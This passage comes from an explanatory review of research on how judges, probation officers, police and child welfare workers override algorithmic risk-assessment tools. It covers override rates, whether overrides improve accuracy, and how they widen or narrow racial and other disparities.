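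Outside the courts, overrides usually change a person's risk level, which then guides how closely officials supervise or protect them. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied federal probation officers, and Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers in Georgia.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, gives the rate at which officers override the system. In the version used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to inform decisions on leave and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi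 algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* gives the override rate for prison staff.

| Place | Who decides | Override rate | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Bail judges | 18% | Rejected 12% of advice to release and 54% of advice to detain | Angelova and colleagues |
| Southeastern county | Bail judges | 47% | Rejected 19% of advice to release and 55% of advice to detain | Bechtel and colleagues |
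| New York City | Judges at the first hearing | 17% to 70% of advice to release, depending on the charge | Stricter than the advice | Goh and colleagues |
| US federal supervision | Probation officers | 11% | About 99% of overrides raised the risk level | Cohen and colleagues |
| Georgia, borderline cases only | Parole officers | 26% | 15% of cases stricter, 11% more lenient | Assamidanov and Powell |
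| Spain | Police | About 5% | Upward only, until 2024 | The Star; Martinez and colleagues |
| Catalonia | Prison staff | 5% or less | Not reported | AlgorithmWatch |

The rates depend heavily on what counts as an override. New York's tool recommended release on recognizance, meaning release without bail or supervision, for 79% of people charged with violent felonies. Judges followed that advice in 30% of those cases and set bail or ordered detention in 41%. Most of the rest got supervised release. Counting supervised release as following the advice would lower the override rate from 70% to about 41%.

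In the southeastern county, pretrial staff advised detention in 78% of cases, although about three-quarters of the people scored 3 or lower out of 6 for risk of missing court. Judges there overrode often, but they may have been reacting more to strict staff than to the PSA.

Goh and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether New York judges considered the advice at all. Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of the recommendations for release in nonviolent felony cases, compared with about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But for most charges, Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people the tool did not recommend for release. They therefore seem more lenient rather than more obedient to the tool.

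Judges differ widely in how often they follow a risk tool's advice. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed advice to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and earlier occupation helped predict how often they did so, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

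When judges departed from the advice, they often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Goh and colleagues found much the same in New York, where judges were also less willing to follow release advice for people without a stable address. The tool already counted criminal history and housing, so these judges were in effect counting them twice.

### Rare overrides in Spain

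The Spanish figures look like the clearest evidence of people deferring to a machine. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) traced the 95% acceptance rate to a 2014 study and concluded that officers were delegating their judgment to the system. It also cited a suggestion that officers question the score less when they are busier. *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement* makes a similar argument about both Spanish tools, and blames automation bias and a defensive culture in the civil service.

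The 95% agreement rate is weaker evidence that officers defer to the tool than it seems. Officers who thought a VioGén score was too high could not lower it, so some of the agreement was compulsory. Officers also enter the answers that produce the score. One who believes a woman is in serious danger may, when unsure of an answer, choose the one that raises the score, and the records would not show an override.

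The Catalan figure is an official's estimate that staff who validate RisCanvi's scores agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". They are agreeing about a prisoner's risk level, and someone who accepts a low rating can still refuse parole. Even so, RisCanvi may change some opinions. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied it, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If staff would be stricter on their own but accept almost every score, the tool must be changing some of their judgments.

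Failing to override a score that is too low can leave a woman unprotected. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had scored 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. Only an officer could have corrected those scores, by raising them by hand, but we can't tell from the totals how many officers had evidence that should have led them to do so. Most women receive low scores, so even a fairly accurate system would miss some who are later killed.

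The new version, introduced in January 2025, asks police for more information and can no longer label a woman as facing no risk.

### Comparing each judge with the tool

To judge whether overrides improve decisions, researchers must estimate what would have happened without them. Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), an influential early study, found that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) built on this research by examining when records of decisions can reveal a mistaken prediction. Angelova and colleagues compare an algorithm with judges who see a tool's advice and can reject it, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

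A strict judge may have a low misconduct rate because she releases only the safest people. So the researchers compare each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80 people out of 100, they compare her results with those of a rule that releases the 80 people with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks people exactly as the tool does will release the same 80 people and get the same result, even if she is stricter than the tool's designers. The comparison can favour the judge or the tool only if they rank people differently.

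Suppose the judge and the tool agree on 70 of the 80 releases. The judge also releases ten people whom the tool would have detained, and detains ten whom it would have released. The selective labels problem arises again here, because court records show how the first ten behaved after release but not how the other ten would have behaved if they had not been in jail.

The way the city assigns cases helps to solve it. Which judge hears a case is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, so the judges receive similar mixes of people but release different shares of them. The researchers estimate the missing outcomes in four steps:

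1. They take everyone whose score falls below a given cut-off, meaning everyone the tool would release at that cut-off.
2. For each judge, they plot the share of this group released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how often the group would commit misconduct if everyone in it went free.
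4. They repeat this for other cut-offs, until they have an estimate for the tool at every judge's release rate.

The line does not have to extend far for low-scoring groups, because many judges already release almost everyone in them. The researchers also correct for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look better or worse than they are.

In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimate that misconduct among released people was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than if the tool had decided whom to release at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random whom to release.

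The 90% figure is fairly secure. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants.

The comparison with chance is less certain. Judges released 83% of people, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. If so, only about 9% of the detained people would have committed misconduct, which means the judges detained safer people than they released. But if the 14.7% estimate is off by one point, the 9% is off by about six. The researchers' alternative method of extending the line gives 13.5% instead of 14.7%, which would imply a misconduct rate of only about 2% among detained people, and that is hard to believe. The share of judges who do no better than chance also has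 a standard error of 14 points, so it could be well under 70%.

The RAND study by Anwar and colleagues offers similar evidence from a simpler comparison. Judges who followed the advice at a high rate released more than three times as many people as judges who followed it at a low rate, but the study found no difference in reoffending between the people assigned to each group. If both groups of judges handled similar cases, the stricter ones detained many more people without detectably reducing crime.

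### What the better judges did differently

Some judges were consistently better than others. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for noise. The judges who seemed better overrode about as often as the rest, so a court could not identify them by their override rates. They also did not differ noticeably in experience, political party or whether they had a law degree. The only characteristic that mattered was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

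Both groups used the facts behind the score in much the same way. They released similar shares of people at each score and reacted similarly when the advice switched from release to detain. The groups differed in how they used information that the tool lacked.

To test this, the researchers built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from the facts in the tool. Each model shows what the judges would have decided if they had applied their usual habits consistently. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they learned something useful from the rest of the file. The others did worse than theirs, so their departures from habit mostly added error.

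The reports contain some clues about how this happened. The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people with the aggravating factors that pretrial staff had noted, which did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The later defendants had nothing to do with that case, and the judge had usually not made the decision to release that person. The better judges did not react noticeably. Across all judges, the stricter decisions had almost no effect on the misconduct rate among those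 released, though the estimate is imprecise.

The better judges set money bail less often and made more use of other conditions, such as supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and orders to stay away from a victim. If those conditions prevent misconduct, the judges' better results may not come entirely from skill at predicting who is risky. In a survey, 28 of the judges ranked the factors they used when deciding on money bail, and the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Those factors could help a judge to predict misconduct or to prevent it.

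### Judges who have other aims

A judge with goals other than preventing misconduct will look like a bad predictor in this kind of study. Suppose she releases a young man because she believes jail would ruin his life, and detains an older man whose risk is slightly lower. The misconduct rate among the people she releases goes up, even though she has not misjudged anyone's risk.

Angelova and colleagues respond that the city's bail judges may legally consider facts about a person only as far as they bear on misconduct, and are explicitly told so. That makes the city a better test than a sentencing court, where punishment and rehabilitation are also legitimate aims and the researchers accept that their method is hard to apply. But some bail judges may quietly pursue other aims despite the rule.

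Some judges might care much more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the researchers checked whether different aims could explain the results. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

Another test compared judges and the tool within groups of defendants who were alike in age, race, education or seriousness of the charge. A judge's preference for young people, for example, can't affect the result when everyone in the comparison is young. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool.

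These checks work well for aims based on recorded characteristics. They cannot rule out that a judge is lenient towards people with sick children or people about to lose a job, because such people appear in every group. Such a judge would be ranking people by something mostly unrelated to risk, so her results would look close to random. The finding that many judges do about as well as chance is therefore equally consistent with unrecorded aims and with carelessness. The weaker judges' reaction to unrelated violent crimes is better evidence of error, since it is hard to think of a lawful aim that would make one person's release depend on another's arrest.

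Wanting to be re-elected may also affect how often judges override advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk people. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

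Judges agreed with the tool more often before elections, without any clear improvement in their decisions. This is close to the test that the Kentucky evidence lacked, and it fits the idea that judges follow advice partly to avoid blame. It is not conclusive, because judges nervous about an election might become stricter with high-risk people whether or not a tool recommended it.

### Overrides in probation and parole

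When a probation officer overrides a risk level, the person usually stays in the community, so researchers can almost always check whether that person was later arrested. Cohen and colleagues used records on 259,571 people under federal supervision to test whether officers' overrides made the risk levels more accurate.

For people whose risk level an officer changed, the original levels predicted arrest within two years with an AUC of 0.67. The new levels had an AUC of 0.56, not much better than chance. Most of this drop came from the 45% of overrides made under a policy for people convicted of sex offences. Officers moved 93% of these people to the highest level, so the levels could no longer separate the riskier people from the rest, and the AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

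Officers' case-by-case overrides, which required a written justification and a supervisor's approval, did much less harm, lowering the AUC from 0.67 to 0.63. The most common reason officers gave was substance abuse, which the tool already included.

Agencies may also use the sex-offence overrides to supervise these people closely because another sex offence would be so serious, even if an arrest is unlikely. The study measured arrests for any crime, so such an override would count as a poor prediction.

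Assamidanov and Powell reached a more favourable conclusion about parole officers in Georgia. They studied 8,352 people whose risk scores were next to a cutoff between supervision levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested for a new crime within three years. More lenient overrides had no clear effect, which suggests that officers could relax supervision for some people without increasing crime.

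The two studies found a similar pattern and interpreted it in opposite ways. In both, people whom officers moved to a stricter level had fewer arrests than the rest of the sample:

| | Stricter override | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Federal supervision, arrested within two years | 15% (includes a few lenient overrides) | 19% (everyone in the study) |
| Georgia parole, arrested within three years | 55% | 62% (officers followed the tool) |

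Cohen and colleagues take the low arrest rate as a sign that officers had overestimated the risk, while Assamidanov and Powell think it shows that closer supervision worked. Either explanation could be right in either place.

The federal researchers argue that supervision can't explain their result, because the overall arrest rate for people with overrides is 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But the two rates have to match, since they count the same arrests among the same people. We can't tell from them how many arrests there would have been under lighter supervision.

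The Georgia study has a related weakness. Although it relies on officers being randomly assigned to parolees, its main estimates compare people who received an override with people who did not, and officers chose who received one. People with stricter overrides had more violent convictions, but they were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for property and drug crimes, so they might have had fewer new arrests anyway. If close supervision reduces crime for almost anyone, stricter overrides will also appear to succeed even when officers have no special insight. Showing that officers choose well would require evidence that the people they pick benefit more than other people with the same score.

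Other research provides little evidence that officers' overrides improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues review several studies, mostly from Canada, in which overrides made risk levels less accurate, including one where lenient overrides outnumbered strict ones. In a study of young people in Ohio, the loss of accuracy was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### Why Dane County's commissioners did better

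In the Wisconsin trial, following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed. The trial tested the recommendations as local officials had written them, and these called for cash bail more often than commissioners set it. The study that found most judges do worse than a tool measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

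A judge can have a better cut-off for releasing people than the tool without being better at ranking them by risk. For example, a commissioner might rank people exactly as the PSA does but give signature bonds to more of them. In the Wisconsin analysis, she would impose unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool. In the analysis by Angelova and colleagues, she would do neither better nor worse, because they compare her with a version of the tool that releases as many people as she does.

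The commissioners may also have had more information, since they heard from both lawyers. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decide from the printed report before the hearing begins, and the prosecutor almost never attends. A judge who learns little beyond the report has few good reasons to override it.

The tools also differed. The PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, whereas the city had built its tool from local data and updated it several times. Angelova and colleagues found that a more advanced machine learning model would have reduced misconduct by only 0.4 percentage points more than the city's simple points system. Overrides are more likely to help where the tool is weak and the judge hears a full account of the case, so neither result necessarily applies to other courts.

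### Control without useful information

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city could release or hold almost anyone, and they rejected more than half of the tool's advice to detain. They therefore had control, if control means only the power to reach a different decision.

People usually leave the decision to a person because they expect that person to catch the tool's mistakes. But most of these judges replaced good advice with worse decisions at least as often as they corrected bad advice. Because the tool did not control the outcome, a defendant's freedom depended partly on which judge was on duty and whether that judge had recently heard about someone else's violent crime.

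The tool still influenced decisions even though judges often overrode it. Release rates in the city fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the advice switched from release to detain. The officials who set that cut-off therefore affected some decisions, while judges made poor overrides in others.

Requiring every judge to follow the tool would prevent good overrides as well as poor ones, and it would give the officials who set the cut-off full control over how many people go free. A court might prefer to let only its best judges override. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did better than the tool, but even with more than three years of records, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

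## Who benefits when judges depart from the tool

Two people with the same score get the same recommendation, but a judge can follow it for one and reject it for the other. Officials often adopt risk tools to make decisions more consistent, and uneven overrides can undo that. Overrides can also protect people whose scores overstate their risk.

### How equal scores can widen a gap

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants all have the same score. Judge A works in a mostly white county and Judge B in a mostly Black one. Before they start using the tool, each judge gives lenient bail to 30% of defendants. The tool then recommends lenient bail for all 200 people. Judge A's rate rises to 60% and Judge B's to 40%, and neither judge considers race.

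| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases heard by Judge A | 80 | 20 |
| Cases heard by Judge B | 20 | 80 |
| Lenient bail before the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Lenient bail with the tool | 56 | 44 |

Both groups gain, but a gap of 12 percentage points opens between them where there was none. A single judge who heard all 200 cases could produce the same totals by discriminating, following the recommendation more readily for white defendants. Researchers can't tell from statewide figures whether the gap comes from such discrimination or from Judges A and B disagreeing about the tool, so they have to compare the decisions of individual judges.

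### Kentucky's lenient recommendation

Kentucky's results resemble the example with two judges. They come from the March 2024 version of Albright's study and do not appear in the main text of the April 2025 version. Before the 2011 law, judges gave lenient bail to about 30% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, whether Black or white. The new recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference of about 8 points remains when Albright compares people with identical scores.

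Black defendants had higher risk scores on average (6.4 against 5.3 out of 24), so more of them fell above the cut-off for lenient bail. Albright calculates that they would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive it even if judges had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so roughly two-thirds of it came from judges' departures from the recommendations.

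Most of the 8-point gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the recommendation, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. The average response was 15 points, but it was about 4 points smaller for every additional 10 points in the Black share of a judge's cases. Stevenson's earlier study of the same law had a similar result, with the change in racial disparities disappearing once she allowed for differences between courts.

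The remaining quarter, about 2 points, could come from chance or from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes a 2019 version of Albright's study in which judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. That would suggest discrimination by individual judges only if the same judges heard cases from both groups.

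Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places, where the public may scrutinise lenient decisions more closely. None of the other explanations she tested, including judges' experience, contested elections, local crime rates and earlier misconduct by people the judge had released, accounted for the pattern. But the link between a judge's caseload and response was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for whether the county was rural. City judges may have resisted the recommendation for reasons unrelated to race, though Black defendants would still have missed out on lenient bail.

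### Virginia, and judges who follow the advice more often

Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable statewide change in racial disparities after Virginia introduced its sentencing tool for nonviolent offenses, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The racial gap did widen in the courts where the tool's recommendation for diversion had reduced sentences most.

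Racial disparities widened partly because Black defendants scored higher on average, even among people for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence. The tool did not use race, but it did use employment and criminal record, and a criminal record partly reflects where police make arrests. The rest of the widening came from judges, who were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Simulations suggest that racial disparities might have grown slightly if judges had followed every recommendation, but this result changes with the assumptions.

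Anwar and colleagues at RAND found that racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges more often followed advice to release defendants. They conclude that disparities would fall if the judges who now reject most of this advice accepted more of it. This is partly arithmetic, because when a judge releases nearly everyone, detention rates can't differ much by race.

These findings are compatible because the effect of following a tool on racial gaps can depend on what the tool recommends and for whom. Kentucky's tool recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, so full adherence would have left a gap of about three points. The gap grew because judges followed the tool only some of the time, and mostly where the defendants were white. In Virginia, Black defendants were less likely to score below the tool's cut-off, so judges who followed it reproduced that difference in their decisions.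 RAND's finding is closer to Kentucky's because it concerns advice to release. More adherence should therefore narrow a gap when the tool recommends leniency for almost everyone, but may widen it when the tool sorts people by facts that differ between races.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Judges in Virginia helped young defendants by overriding the tool, which scored them harshly. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants under 23 with older ones, before and after the tool was introduced, and simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

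| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | Simulated full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

On these figures, judges spared young defendants nearly three-quarters of the increase in incarceration that the tool's recommendations implied. Young defendants still faced more incarceration than they would have without any tool.

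Judges can defend overriding the tool to spare young defendants in open court, because there is a tradition of leniency towards the young. But these defendants are among the most likely to reoffend, so sparing them prevents less crime, and legislators might weigh that trade-off differently. The defence is weaker at bail hearings in jurisdictions where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

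### Poorer and richer defendants

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) tested whether judges react differently to the same risk information when a defendant is poor. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises the experiment, in which the researchers randomly gave each of 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a written case. The defendant had a drug conviction and could receive probation, jail or prison. In two versions he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version of each pair also included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men.

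| Chance that the judge chose jail or prison | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The information made sentences harsher for the poorer man and more lenient for the richer one. The two changes were almost the same size, so the average across both defendants stayed at about 53%.

The researchers think the risk assessment turned judges' attention to the future, so that poverty looked like a reason to expect more offending instead of a partial explanation for the crime that reduced the blame. This fits the results, but the researchers did not observe the judges' reasoning, and each judge saw only one case. If the explanation is right, judges who saw the assessment were adding their own guess to the score, because the assessment gave both men the same risk.

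The effect is probably smaller in real courts. The researchers deliberately wrote a borderline case, where irrelevant facts are most likely to influence a decision. A real judge has a fuller file and meets the defendant. The researchers also warn that the result may not extend to other crimes or to people with low scores.

### Child welfare workers and racial gaps

Studies of child protection hotlines have found overrides that narrowed a racial gap. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the child will be placed in foster care. A call screener then decides whether to send an investigator. For the highest scores, investigation is the default and only a supervisor can override it.

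Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) is the researchers' own plain account. After publication, the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated the work with these results:

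| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Most of the workers interviewed had not set out to narrow the gap. According to GroupLens, they described it as a side effect of judging each case in context.

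The size of the tool's gap depends on the cut-off. The simulation assumes an investigation for every child rated high risk, or 58% of all children, which is more than the workers investigated. At the county's stricter cut-off for default investigations, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in the same data would be investigated, a gap of 11.7 points, which is still wider than the workers' gap. It is unclear whether the workers gave up accuracy to achieve their smaller gap. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data and 2 points less accurate in the corrected data, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

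Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, dispute the value of the comparison, calling it "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compare workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before its introduction, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among families with the same score, it roughly halved a 6.4-point gap.

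The gap shrank most, by 6 points, among the highest-scoring families, where overriding the default required a supervisor. This suggests that workers' discretion had been producing part of the gap and that the default limited that discretion. The gap across all families grew again in later years, but the improvement among the highest scorers lasted. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result.

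The two groups of researchers are answering different questions and can both be right. Workers with the tool may have been more even-handed than either the tool alone or workers without it. The default led to more investigations of high-scoring families, including white families whom workers had previously passed over. Workers could still decline to investigate many other families whom a strict rule would have included. The size of the improvement is less certain. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures, which cover a shorter period and count children instead of reports, show that the gap fell by less than one point.

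A randomised trial in another county also found that workers and a tool can correct each other. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 children, with teams of social workers able to consult a similar score for a random selection of families. Teams without the score investigated low-risk Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores, while the rates were about the same when teams had the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the groups compared had as few as 23, so the true difference could be much smaller.

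Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool alone would have subjected Hispanic and low-income children to more unequal scrutiny than the workers did. The tool therefore seems to have reduced disparity in the workers' decisions for one group, while the workers limited the disparity it would have caused for others. Fairness improved more in larger teams, so the result may apply less to bail, where one judge usually decides alone.

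### Telling judgment from bias

Overrides that benefit some groups more than others reflect human judgment if the decision-maker has a relevant reason and applies it to everyone it fits, but they are a return of bias if the decision-maker is lenient with one group and not with another on the same facts. Virginia's treatment of young defendants is close to the first case, and the experiment with richer and poorer defendants is close to the second. Kentucky's gap mostly fits neither. Black defendants there gained less because of the counties where police arrested them, and each judge may still have treated defendants alike.

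Agreement rates broken down by race can reveal a gap but not its cause. To check whether a judge treats similar people of different races differently, researchers also need to know which judge decided each case, and the cases should reach judges more or less at random.

Researchers need the rest of the case file, as well as the score, to tell whether departures from a tool are biased. In Allegheny County, Cheng and Chouldechova found that child welfare workers investigated Black and white families at different rates at most scores, but that other features of the cases accounted for the difference. One of these was a software fault that displayed wrong scores for some families, often too low. Workers could still look up the correct records, and they were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low. The fault affected Black and white families unequally, so some families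 with the same displayed score had different predicted risks. But adjusting for the file can hide bias if the allegations or criminal record in it result from unequal treatment.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges to cases in New York City to estimate how often Black and white defendants would commit misconduct if all of them were released. They concluded that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

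The same method could test overrides. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants share a score, and judges detain 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. If researchers estimate that 15 people in each group would commit misconduct if released, risk cannot explain the ten extra detentions. If the estimates are 25 for Black defendants and 15 for white defendants, the score has understated the risk for Black defendants relative to white defendants, and the judges may have noticed a real difference. Even then, new arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so researchers should check missed court dates separately.

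Outcomes are little help in judging departures made for aims other than preventing misconduct, because a judge who is lenient with a young man because he seems less to blame is not making a claim about his risk. The useful evidence is the reason the judge recorded at the time, together with all the cases where the same reason could have applied. In Virginia, that would mean checking whether young Black defendants received the same allowance for their age as young white defendants with the same score and offence.

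## Experiments with simulated cases

A court file shows what a judge decided, but not what she would have decided without the advice. In an experiment with written cases, researchers can ask participants for an answer before and after showing them the advice, change the advice while keeping the case the same, and choose past cases whose outcomes are already known. Most participants are members of the public who signed up online. They read a few lines about each defendant, and their answers affect only a small payment.

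### Answers before and after the advice

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, showed 50 real cases from Broward County, Florida, to 103 people in the United States, about three-quarters of whom said they had served on a jury. Each case listed the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. Participants said whether they thought the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right about 68% of defendants, and answered again.

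Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%), switching to the program's answer 340 times and away from it 50 times. Agreement with the program rose from 71.7% to 77.3%.

That is a rise of 5.6 percentage points, which happens to match the net rise in the Dane County trial. In this experiment the researchers could also count every change, and the total was only two points above the net figure. People rarely reacted against the advice, though commissioners may behave differently.

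Before they saw the program's predictions, participants had disagreed with 1,458 of them, and they kept their own answer in about three-quarters of those cases. The researchers report that predictions of no new crime changed more answers than predictions of a new crime. But participants were more pessimistic than the program, so they had many more lenient predictions to disagree with:

| | Program predicted a new crime | Program predicted no new crime |
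|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,648 | 3,502 |
| Participant disagreed before seeing the prediction | 309 | 1,149 |
| Participant disagreed afterwards | 229 | 939 |
| Fall in disagreement | 26% | 18% |

When participants disagreed with the program, they were if anything slightly more likely to defer to a harsh prediction than to a lenient one. Lenient predictions changed more answers because participants disagreed with them more often.

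### Feedback and payment

Participants were right in 60.2% of cases before the advice and 61.6% after it, and they would have been right more often if they had copied the program. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried several ways to get people to use it more. They told some participants the true outcome after every case, far more feedback than any judge gets. For some of these groups, they arranged the early cases so that the program was mostly right, and for others so that it was mostly wrong. None of this noticeably changed how people responded to the advice, but each group had only 20 people, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

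Paying participants for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the advice. Fining them more heavily for one kind of mistake changed what they predicted before they saw the advice, but not how they reacted to it. They became more responsive only when they were paid to agree with the program, changing about 14% to 16% of their answers, roughly twice the usual rate.

In the stricter version of that scheme, participants earned 10 pence whenever they matched the program, right or wrong. If they disagreed with it, they earned 20 pence when they were right and lost 50 pence when they were wrong, so disagreeing was worthwhile only if they were at least 86% sure of being right. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model of a judge who fears blame, a mistake is likewise worse for the judge if she made it against the advice. The experiment supports one part of the shared-blame account, that such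 a penalty makes people follow advice, but it can't show that real judges face one.

Accuracy under the stricter scheme was 64.5%, which may be due to chance because the group was so small. In the model, penalties never improve decisions, but the judge in the model already uses the advice well. These participants had been ignoring a program that predicted better than they did, so pressure to follow it could have helped them.

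### Telling good advice from bad

People who keep the final say are supposed to notice when the advice is wrong. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether they can. They asked 554 people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants, and a randomly chosen group also saw a risk tool's estimate. The researchers scored each answer with the formula

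*score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 if the person committed misconduct and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% for someone who stayed out of trouble scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

| | Average score | People wrongly rated above the 50% risk line |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The tool improved people's predictions, but fewer than a quarter of those who saw it outperformed it. Their opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases. Participants who were most confident in their own predictions tended to do slightly worse. In another experiment, Green and Chen again found that people did not rely on a tool more when it was performing better.

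Among the 2019 participants, 156 described how they had used the tool. Of these, 79 started from its estimate and adjusted it, while 58 made their own judgment first and then took the estimate into account. Both groups averaged a score of 0.79. The ten people who just copied the tool scored highest, at 0.81. If anchoring did much harm, those who judged first should have done better than those who started from the estimate. But participants chose their own method, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if a court required judges to decide first.

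Copying the tool was a good strategy partly because participants, by design, saw only the five facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no basis for correcting it. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County, by contrast, could check a faulty score against a family's records. A person needs some independent information to catch a tool's mistake, and most of these experiments provide none.

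### Unequal responses to the same advice

Green and Chen also measured how far the tool moved people's estimates. If participants without the tool put a defendant's risk at 30%, the tool's estimate is 50%, and participants with the tool put the risk at 42%, the tool has moved the estimate 12 of the possible 20 points, an influence of 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the tool more weight than their own judgment.

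When the tool's estimate was lower than the one people would have made alone, it had the same influence for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Green and Chen describe the influence as 25.9% stronger for Black defendants, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. The tool raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and that 1.2-point gap could be due to chance.

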